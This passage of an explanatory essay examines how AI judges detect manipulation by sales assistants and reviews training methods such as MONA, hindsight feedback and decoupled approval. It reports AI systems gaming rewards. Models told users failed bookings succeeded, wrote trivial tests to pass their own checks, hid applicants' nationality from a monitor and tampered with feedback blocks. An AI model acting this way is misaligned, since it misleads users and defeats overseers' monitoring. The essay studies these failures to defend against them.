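The annotators gave the same manipulation rating to only 6 of the 17 conversations. Alpha is still 0.61 because many of their disagreements were small. With so few conversations, the true rate of identical ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%, assuming the sample was typical apart from chance variation.

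The sample also included conversations in which the model had no hidden aim, and the annotators' manipulation ratings separated these from the others almost perfectly. Obvious contrasts like this raise alpha. A hybrid test removes many of the obvious cases before the judge sees them, so the same two annotators would probably have a lower alpha on the remaining cases.

The researchers gave a model judge the same instructions, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. The sample is again small, so plausible values range from about 0.1 to 0.8. A correlation also doesn't show whether the model and the humans use the scale in the same way. In the conversations that had a hidden aim, the human ratings for pursuing one averaged 4.54, but the model's averaged 2.17. A developer who blocked every conversation rated 3 or higher would therefore block most of these conversations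 using the human ratings, but probably miss many using the model's.

Larger collections exist, but most contain different kinds of material. *The Hidden Puppet Master* lists one with 13,000 annotations of film dialogue and another with 1,063 courtroom transcripts. A screenwriter usually wants the audience to recognise a manipulative character, while an assistant on commission gains nothing if users notice its manipulation. High agreement on films would therefore be weak evidence that manipulation in insurance chats can be judged reliably.

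### Clear examples and edge cases

The DeepMind researchers collected many more labels in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read cards with one-sided arguments, and then rated their view again. Afterwards they could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for a donation. The charities, investment funds and food supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

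The model had a covert goal in every conversation, such as persuading the participant to oppose a policy. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they did not mention the cues and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

A prompted language model then checked every response in the public policy experiments for the eight cues. To test this judge, the researchers gathered 5,401 labels on 499 responses from 271 conversations. On clear examples, labelled by two to five outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. The researchers also built a harder set, mostly from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with many edge cases and no obviously innocent ones. Two people labelled each response, and the judge matched their labels only 57.3% of the time. When it reported a cue, they disagreed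 about 30% of the time.

In a further check on a few of the hard responses, alpha was 0.15 between experts and the model judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently, if conservatively, than laypeople do. They may be right, but 0.15 is still close to chance. The result also makes the 57.3% harder to interpret, because if the people who labelled the hard set agreed with experts no better than chance, some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

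Even so, the gap between 5% errors on clear examples and 43% on hard ones supports the earlier invented example's assumption that most of the judge's errors are in the cases the screen passes on to it. The error rate on those cases could be well below 43%, because the researchers chose the hard set for its difficulty. But a developer who tests a judge only on clear examples will greatly overestimate how well it handles the remaining cases.

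### What a transcript leaves out

In the public policy experiments, the model used cues far more often when the researchers told it to, but this made little difference to what participants believed or did.

| Condition | Responses with a cue | Participants whose view grew stronger | Participants who donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert goal and instructions to use cues | 30.3% | 56% | 15% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 55% | 15% |
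| Cards | not measured | 47% | 12% |

The third column includes only participants who started out neutral or leaning towards the side that the model or the cards supported. The two groups that talked to the model did not differ significantly on any outcome.

The other domains gave mixed results. In finance, 49% of participants came to hold their views more strongly when the model had instructions to use cues, compared with 42% when it had only the goal. In health, among participants who initially leaned the other way, 55% switched to the supplement the model promoted when it had the instructions, compared with 41% when it didn't. The researchers counted cues only in public policy, so it isn't clear whether cues caused these differences.

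The link to persuasion also varied by cue. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting, in which case the appeals may not have made persuasion less likely.

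*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a similar result. The researchers applied the prompts from four published detection methods to all 1,035 conversations, and nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The best score, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. When models instead predicted each person's new belief from the conversation and the original belief, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.38 to 0.46. These predictions were still typically off by 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average belief change of about 16 points.

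The judges may still have been right about manipulation despite these findings. If manipulation means influencing someone by wrongful means, an assistant that invents a deadline has done something wrong even if the user ignores it. The DeepMind researchers also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. But a developer can't use the number of flagged messages to estimate how many people the assistant misled, because that requires a comparison group, which a judge reading one transcript doesn't have. Participants' responses also varied by country, and results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

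A transcript may also lack facts needed to judge the process. It doesn't show whether an offer really ends tonight, what the user's present policy covers, or whether the user already knew how rare toaster fires are. The developer can give the judge the company's records and the policy document, which would settle the first two questions, but the judge would often still have to guess what the user knew.

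### From one task to another

How much a model manipulates can vary greatly between tasks. This matters to a developer who has tested a judge on insurance chats and may want to use it for a medical or tutoring assistant as well. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks, including bargaining, sales and sorting email. For the first five tasks, they ranked the models by how much each manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order in every task and 0 no relation. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

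Some of this variation may come from the different measures. In debates, the researchers counted how often the model shifted the beliefs of a jury, and in a game about a shared resource they measured how little it contributed. A model could do one and not the other. With only six models, each correlation is also imprecise. Still, the results give a developer little reason to assume that an assistant that behaved well in one product will behave well in another, or that a judge tested on the first product's typical messages has been tested on the kinds of messages the second will produce.

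In the sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and a program compared the model's answers with the product's specification. The quality of the product affected the rate of false and misleading answers more than the model's instructions or incentives did. A known defect created the strongest reason to mislead, because an honest answer would lose the sale. An insurance company testing a judge should therefore include many conversations about policies with serious exclusions. It could also have a program check the factual answers, as Zaman and colleagues did, so that the judge has more time to assess pressure and emphasis.

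### Verdicts that change under challenge

Model judges can be very consistent as long as nobody argues with them. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to pick the better of two answers in each of 100 pairs. When they asked again, only 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed, rising to 74% when they told the judge that outside experts disagreed.

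These figures come from a stress test in which every challenge opposed the original verdict. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts reversed. Overall, the judges moved towards the answers the challenges favoured no more than they did after a neutral request. Pressure made the verdicts unstable without giving the challenger reliable control over them.

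In the stress test, 64% of the judges' reversals replaced a verdict that matched human preferences with one that conflicted with them. The judges reversed a larger share of the conflicting verdicts (54%) than of the matching ones (45%), but most of the original verdicts matched. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify easily reversed verdicts, because it was always at least 70 out of 100.

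Verdicts were less stable on difficult pairs, which is the most worrying result for a hybrid test. When challenged, the two judges reversed 43% of verdicts on pairs where they had first agreed and 75% on pairs where they had disagreed. The remaining cases are likely to resemble the pairs that divided the judges. However, Dutta and Moharir studied the general quality of answers, not manipulation, and newer models may be harder to sway.

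As a simple precaution, the judge could decide once, from a fixed record, without hearing from the assistant under review. If the developer allows appeals, it could require each one to present a new fact, such as a record showing that a deadline was genuine, and send it to a new judge who hasn't seen the argument over the first verdict. The original record could still put pressure on the judge, because it includes what the assistant told the user, such as "experts agree." Dutta and Moharir did not test whether such remarks affect a first verdict.

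### When training uses the verdicts

A judge can become less reliable when a developer uses its verdicts to train the assistant. In an early demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

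The researchers then had another model remove the conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. The assistant stopped lying openly but began steering users away from booking, which was harder for that model to recognise.

This can happen even if the assistant has not worked out how the judge decides. Filtering removes the harmful conversations the judge recognises and keeps the ones it misses. If users rate some of the missed conversations highly, training will favour the behaviour in them.

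Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, though none of the four versions Williams and colleagues tried was clearly best. In therapy-like conversations, the judge caught much of the overt harm, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that passed the filter. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change even in the most harmful models. The models were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, so the experiments don't show how often current assistants would behave this way.

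An assistant's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, would not necessarily expose such behaviour. Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning of a model trained on the therapy-like conversations and found that the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Penalising the reasoning could make matters worse, because an assistant marked down for writing that it planned to frighten a user might learn to leave out the plan and frighten the user anyway.

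A judge can still gain useful evidence by reading a model's reasoning, but can't assume the reasoning is complete. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi writes that the Google model of that name has readable reasoning by default. According to the post, the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

A developer who uses a judge to filter training data, or rewards a model for the judge's approval, can't treat that judge's later approval as proof that manipulation has declined. Independent evidence could come from reviewers whose verdicts weren't used in training, or from records such as cancelled policies and complaints.

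### Noise or moral disagreement

Two reviewers may disagree because one was tired or skimmed the conversation, or because both read it carefully but hold different views about how much pressure a seller may use. Agreement statistics don't distinguish these explanations, but a company could do so by having the same reviewers label the same messages again some weeks later.

Suppose two different reviewers disagree on 30% of messages, and a single reviewer disagrees with their own earlier label on 10%. If each reviewer has a fixed chance of condemning each message, the disagreement divides neatly:

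```
between reviewers  =  within one reviewer  +  stable differences
       30%         =          10%          +         20%
```

One third of the disagreement would then come from individual reviewers labeling the same case inconsistently. This could be an underestimate, because reviewers who remember their first label will seem more consistent than they are.

The stable differences may come from misunderstandings rather than moral disagreement. One reviewer may think that false urgency includes genuine deadlines, and another may have a mistaken idea of how common floods are. The company could clarify the instructions, give everyone the same facts and repeat the exercise. If reviewers still disagree, as the parent and the history teacher did earlier, they more likely have different values.

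The published figures only hint at why annotators disagree. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the annotators agreed much more about whether the model pursued a hidden aim (alpha 0.80) than about how manipulative it was (alpha 0.61). They may have understood the conversations in the same way but judged them by different standards. However, people with identical values can also use a vague scale differently, and 17 conversations are too few to tell which explanation is right. The near-zero alpha between experts and laypeople in the DeepMind study could likewise come from careless labelling or from the two groups having different ideas of manipulation.

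The distinction determines whether more reviewers would help. If each reviewer independently gives the right label 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But if reviewers differ because of their values, adding more of them only measures more precisely how opinion is divided. A model trained on majority verdicts would learn to answer "manipulative" whether 55% or 95% of reviewers thought so.

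### What the judge should report

A judge that returns a single number, such as 0.7, leaves out information the developer needs. The number might mean that 70% of reviewers would call the message manipulative even if they knew all the facts. Or it might mean there is a 70% chance that a deadline in the message is invented, and that nearly everyone would condemn the message if it were. In the first case the company has to decide whose standard to apply, and in the second it should check its records.

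A more useful report would name the suspected tactic, quote the relevant sentence, list the facts the verdict depends on, and estimate how reviewers would divide. For the toaster fire story, the report might include that the story is true, that such fires are extremely rare, and that reviewers would probably split over whether telling it is manipulative. The company still has to send or block the message, but it can set a rule for divided cases in advance, such as blocking a message if at least 40% of reviewers would object. People could then criticise the 40% threshold, which they can't do if the judge reduces a divided opinion to a yes or no.

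The company could also show part of the report to the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that named manipulative tactics in the model's replies, explained how they might work and pointed out the hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than those of people without the interface. But the shoppers in the e-book experiment made much the same choices with or without a general warning and "Sponsored" labels. Explaining a tactic where it occurs may work better than a general notice, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

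In earlier interviews, Smith and colleagues found that 12 people who tried a prototype noticed short tags beneath individual messages but rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation. The final design kept the tags and let users open a longer explanation. The model in the main experiment always had a harmful aim, so the results don't show what happens when the judge flags an honest message. Before using such an interface, an insurance company would need to test it on honest conversations too, to find out how often a mistaken flag leads someone on a flood plain to ignore an accurate warning.

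## What happens when causal constraints and judgment are trained together?

A warning that names a tactic reaches the user only after the assistant has learned to use that tactic. MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, intervenes earlier by combining a causal restriction with an overseer's approval during training. It is the closest thing to a hybrid test that researchers have tried, but its experiments involve computer code, loan applications and boxes on a grid, not persuading people, so they bear on manipulation only by analogy.

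### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and training credits each action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow.

In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways in which a trained system can come to take the future into account. Training can pass later rewards back to earlier actions, which they call foresight via optimization. Or the person who sets the reward can score an action more highly because they expect it to be useful later, which they call foresight via reward. MONA removes the first kind and relies on the second:

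```
ordinary training:  reward now + expected later rewards
MONA:               reward now + overseer's approval now
```

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may research the question for weeks or ask the system to explain itself, but must not look at what the action led to.

Suppose the assistant can open with a question about the user's house or with a vague warning about "what happened to people in your area". A reviewer scores the question 0.8 and the warning 0.7. Neither leads to an immediate sale, but 20% of users later buy after the question and 35% after the warning, and each sale is worth 1. Ordinary training adds the expected value of later sales to the reviewer's scores, which gives 1.00 for the question and 1.05 for the warning, so the assistant learns to warn. MONA leaves out the later sales,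 so the scores stay at 0.8 and 0.7 and the assistant learns to ask. If the reviewer had scored the warning higher than the question, MONA would have taught the assistant to warn.

### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about instrumental control incentives by tracing directed paths from the action to the reward. The two training methods have different paths:

```
ordinary:  action → present state → later states → later rewards
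MONA:      action → present state → present reward and approval
```

An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval of its present action. Later rewards still train later actions, but they don't count towards the present one.

This cut depends on when an effect leads to reward, whereas a path-specific objective depends on the kind of effect. With MONA, nobody has to list the delicate states or predict how they would have developed by default. If the first message makes the user afraid, trusting or tired, and this helps sell a policy three messages later, that message gets no credit for the sale. But if a message frightens the user into buying at once, and the immediate reward includes the commission, the message gets full credit. An insurance company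 would therefore also have to keep the commission out of the immediate reward.

An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence its approver. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. How much this matters for manipulation depends on who the rater is. If the company's reviewers score the messages, the assistant has an incentive to mislead the reviewers. If users rate the messages themselves, it has an incentive to manipulate the users, one message at a time. MONA does not help with a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, because each flattering answer gets its own good rating.

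MONA does help with slower influence. The adviser described earlier gained from making its user more reliant on it only because later rounds counted. Under MONA they don't count, so today's answer gets no credit for making the user easier to please next month.

As with path-specific objectives, removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Steps that each look best on their own may happen to form a harmful strategy. A model may also have learned goals elsewhere in its training and choose an action now that commits its later self to them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern but not inevitable.

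### Tests, loans and a camera

The experiments test for multi-step reward hacking, which is earning a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In the two language-model experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

In one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The program's score was mainly the share of the tests it passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved these problems too well to learn much from the training.

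The researchers trained ten models with MONA and ten with ordinary training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary models typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, one tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The ordinary models scored higher than the MONA models on the tests they had written themselves, but lower on high-quality tests the researchers had held back. An AI sales assistant might similarly convince a customer that only the premium matters, then recommend a cheap policy with poor cover.

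In the loan experiment, the same model summarised each application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

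In five runs with each method, the MONA models came close to that limit and the ordinary models exceeded it. The monitor rarely flagged either. To test whether nationality was responsible, the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The ordinary models' scores fell sharply, while the MONA models' scores did not change.

The ordinary models had hidden nationality in the tone of their summaries. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the summary mentioned a low debt-to-income ratio, and when she was English, it stressed how little money she had left. This is the closest the main experiments come to manipulation, because a slanted account of someone's finances changes a decision without mentioning the real reason. However, the model slanted the account for its own later use.

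In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid it. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Developers therefore can't assume that a tactic will stay visible as long as nobody penalises it.

The third experiment used a simple program on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, but a camera ended the game when it saw one go in. The intended solution was to push in a single box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, whereas a MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Even when the overseer's forecasts were very noisy, the researchers could still find a planning horizon that gave good results without the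 cheating, though the agent needed to plan several steps ahead to finish the task.

Another set of runs started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour training favours, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

### When the approver sees what happened

In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the rating of the summary with an outcome. A frozen model, which they no longer trained, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval.

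```
summary → frozen model's decision → approval of the summary
```

The agent again made use of nationality, learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to favour one nationality. The theorem allows for this, because it leaves the agent an incentive to influence its approval. Approval now depended on a later decision, which restored the path that MONA had cut. This variation is also closer to persuasion than the main experiment, since the agent was swaying a separate reader.

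The same could happen at the insurance company if its reviewers scored a message after learning whether the customer bought, or after reading a grateful reply. They might then reward the assistant for frightening people into gratitude. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies them to the insurance assistant.

| Source of approval | What it could mean for the assistant | Main weakness |
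|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | An adviser asks whether this message would help them complete the conversation | Rejects good messages that the adviser couldn't follow up |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action is if the system carries on | A reviewer asks whether the message seems useful at this point | The reviewer can misjudge the message |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | Traders bet on how the conversation will score | Traders may foresee that a hidden trick will work, and raise its score |
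| Overseer finishes the task and uses the result | An adviser takes over the conversation | The message can steer the adviser |
| The system finishes the task in a simulation | The assistant talks to a simulated customer | Rewards any trick that works on the simulated customer |
| Overseer uses the real outcome | The reviewer's score follows the real sale | Recreates ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, but hiding every consequence from the reviewer can be impractical. In the comments on the blog post, Shah recommends that the reviewer of a system that operates a computer see the immediate result of each action, which would help the system avoid silly errors such as clicking the wrong link. In a sales conversation, the immediate result is the user's reply, which may already express the panic or misplaced trust that the message caused, so showing the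 reviewer that reply is probably riskier than showing the next page in a computer task.

Real reviewers are also expensive, so a company would probably train a model to imitate them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in the grid game. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates was the approval.

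In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time. In the data released with MONA, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with perfect approval. With ordinary training, it did so 7.7% of the time and cheated 91.5% of the time. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training. The pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

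### The case for hindsight

An approver who can't see the outcome has to predict it, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing people a simulated outcome before asking for their feedback. They contrast two estimates of how well a conversation served someone:

```
foresight = expected benefit, given what the person now believes
hindsight = expected benefit, given what a separate model predicts
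```

If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to enjoy it and gives a good rating. The predictions of a separate model that never reads the conversation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't make them more favorable by talking to the customer.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase lacked a feature they required. Otherwise, their score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

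One assistant was trained on feedback that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. It earned a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers scored −0.71 on average. When the simulated customers saw outcomes before giving feedback, the average score rose to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the outcomes came from the assistant's own model, which simulated them less accurately.

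The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Buyers found out whether their product met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
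| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is stronger evidence about people being misled than MONA's experiments provide, because real people received the advice. The nearly identical initial ratings also show that customer satisfaction can be a poor measure of an assistant's honesty.

But the comparison doesn't separate the timing of the feedback from the information the raters had. The customers who rated the conversation immediately could not see the product's features. A reviewer with the specifications could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without waiting for any outcome. MONA allows such a review because the specifications are not a consequence of the assistant's message.

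Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback addresses single-step reward hacking but can encourage multi-step reward hacking, as the frozen loan model did. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would rather keep foresight and find other ways to help overseers judge single steps. The two experiments also measured different kinds of outcome. Nothing the assistant writes can change a television's resolution or the customer's requirement. In the loan experiment, the outcome itself rewarded discrimination, so showing it to the approver made matters worse.

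Hindsight feedback can catch some manipulation in insurance sales but miss other kinds. If an assistant falsely says that a policy covers floods, the buyer finds out when a flood claim is rejected. But if the assistant has taught someone to dread floods, they may still be glad they bought an overpriced policy, even after a dry year. Their feedback would then reward the assistant for the fear it caused. The theory behind the method takes the person's underlying preferences as given, so it does not address an assistant that changes them.

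### Scoring a message the assistant didn't send

Two older designs addressed parts of the same problem. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) dealt with agents that interfere with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and receives approval for the other.

Suppose the insurance assistant is equally likely to send a plain message, which deserves 6 points, or a flattering one, which deserves 4. If it actually sends the flattering message, the reviewer becomes more generous and adds 5 points to whatever they score next.

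| | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 6 | 4 |
| Average score if the reviewer scores the message sent | 6 | 9 |
| Average score if the reviewer scores an independently drawn message | 8.5 | 6.5 |

With ordinary approval, flattery scores higher than the plain message. With decoupled approval, the assistant sends flattery half the time regardless of which message the reviewer is scoring, so the reviewer's generosity raises both scores equally and the plain message keeps its 2-point lead.

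Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if the interference raises or lowers all scores by the same amount. They admit that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises its own score more than the scores of other actions. A message such as "responsible advisers always describe the worst case" may do this by raising the reviewer's opinion of frightening messages but not of plain ones. Persuasion often works by changing someone's view of a particular thing, so the assumption looks especially doubtful for manipulation.

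The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. Physical blocks in that world recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could move them.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
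| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard training algorithms. The last row shows how often tampering happened more or less by accident, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Short-sighted training on approval accounted for most of the improvement, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task with secure feedback, so the agents had a much better judge than a company could expect to have for manipulation.

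The detector, like the conversation filter described earlier, became less reliable once it was used in training. It had caught every tampering episode by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But the agent trained against it learned to nudge two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. MONA and decoupled approval are meant to make undetected tricks unrewarding, so that less depends on catching them.

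### Penalising changes in what people want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) have designers decide beforehand which changes in users' preferences are acceptable, rather than approve single actions. Training then penalises departures from those changes.

A neural network first learns from past behaviour how users' preferences respond to what they see. The designers can then simulate how a new recommender would change people before they release it. As their baselines for acceptable change, Carroll and colleagues used the preferences people started with and those they would develop if a recommender showed them random items. The training objective adds together three scores for the same recommendations:

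```
engagement judged by the user's current preferences
+ engagement judged by the user's starting preferences
+ engagement judged by preferences under random recommendations
```

If a recommender turns someone into a fan of content they would otherwise dislike, it scores well on the first line and badly on the other two. Simulated users produced these results:

| Score | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
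|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

The higher sum in the last column is unsurprising, because only that recommender was trained on the sum. The drop in engagement is more informative. It was about 30%, in a simulation designed to reward changing people's preferences. The short-sighted recommender also pulled users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly. Cutting the paths through later rewards, as MONA does, may therefore leave much unwanted influence in place.

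These figures came from training and evaluating directly on the simulated users, but a real company would have only a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained on such a model, the recommender with the penalty still scored 15.52 with the simulated users, while the one without it scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the score of the recommender without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice its true value. Such a model could help a developer choose between designs, but it would be risky to release a recommender just because its estimated score was above a fixed threshold.

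Unlike MONA, the penalty can catch a change that happens within a single step. But it needs a model of how people change, and it also has the problems of choosing a baseline and discouraging welcome changes, as described earlier.

### When the cost is worth paying

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate what it might lose with a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its point would not have approved it. A surprising way to win at Go is still a win, because the rules define winning exactly, but a surprising way to sell insurance may be a new form of manipulation.

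The size of the loss depends on the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecasts match the value of acting optimally, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the forecasts describe how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results are in terms of the specified reward, so they don't show that the policy is good for anyone if that reward is wrong.

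The insurance assistant would lose useful messages whose value reviewers don't anticipate. For example, asking about a basement early on might turn out to prevent many people from buying too little cover. Reviewers could start approving the question once someone explained why it helps. But if the company automatically fitted the approval scores to past results, the assistant would again be learning from outcomes that nobody had to understand.

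In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They expected that developers could detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious damage, and recommended more monitoring first. That advice depends on what monitors can catch, which a developer would have to judge again for a newer model.

They also allowed for exceptions when even a low rate of disguised failure is unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to find every case. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Developers often have reason to distrust monitors for manipulation, because judges do poorly on difficult examples. Whether MONA is worth its drawbacks depends on the product. A company that sells car insurance in a five-minute chat would gain little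 from it, since one frightening message can do all the damage. MONA would be more useful for an assistant that advises the same person for months and could benefit from gradually changing what they trust, fear or want.

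## How do errors in the two stages compound?

Methods like MONA change what an assistant learns, but a company will probably still want to check some finished messages before users see them. If it uses a causal screen and a judge to do this, their combined error rate depends on which cases reach the judge and whether the two tend to fail on the same cases, as well as on how accurate each one is.

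Doctors face a similar problem when they order tests in sequence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule called "believe the extreme", under which only patients with an unclear first result take a second test. A hybrid test whose screen both blocks and clears messages follows the same rule, so much of the statistical work on medical tests also applies to it.

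### Adding up the errors

A manipulative message gets through if the screen clears it, or if the screen passes it on and the judge misses it. A legitimate message can be stopped in two corresponding ways. The overall rates are therefore sums:

```
false clearance rate = C + P × M
wrongful block rate  = B + Q × W
```

The screen clears a share C of all manipulative messages and passes a share P to the judge, which misses a share M of those. The screen blocks a share B of all legitimate messages and passes a share Q to the judge, which blocks a share W of those.

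In the earlier invented example, an assistant sent 10,000 messages, 500 of them manipulative, and the rates were:

```
false clearance rate = 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.25     (125 of 500)
wrongful block rate  = 0.01 + 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.0535   (508 of 9,500)
```

| | False clearances | Wrongful blocks | All errors | Cases judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid test | 125 | 508 | 633 | 3,005 |
| Judge alone | 75 | 475 | 550 | 10,000 |

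Both totals include the judge's 488 errors on the remaining cases. These cancel when we subtract one total from the other, which leaves only the cases that the screen decides:

```
hybrid test − judge alone = screen's errors − judge's errors on the same cases
         633 − 550        =       145       −       62
```

The hybrid test is therefore more accurate only if the screen makes fewer errors than the judge would on the cases the screen decides. In the example, the screen makes more than twice as many. The company does save labour, since the judge reads 3,005 messages instead of 10,000.

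The calculation assumes that the judge does equally well on the remaining cases with or without a screen. If the company used the saved time for more careful reading, the hybrid test would do better once this prevented more than 83 of the 488 errors, lowering the judge's error rate on these cases from 16.2% to below 13.5%.

The same condition applies separately to the screen's blocking rule and its clearing rule. Suppose the judge's 62 errors fall evenly across the legitimate messages that the screen decides. The judge would then wrongly block about 1 of the 95 that the screen blocks and about 61 of the 6,650 that it clears. The blocking rule therefore adds about 94 errors, while the clearing rule replaces 61 wrongful blocks with 50 false clearances. If the company kept only the clearing rule, total errors would be about 539, slightly fewer than the judge makes alone.

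But 125 manipulative messages would still get through, compared with 75 for the judge alone. A company that considers one false clearance as bad as two wrongful blocks would do better without the screen, unless it thinks the saved labour is worth the difference.

### Which cases to pass on

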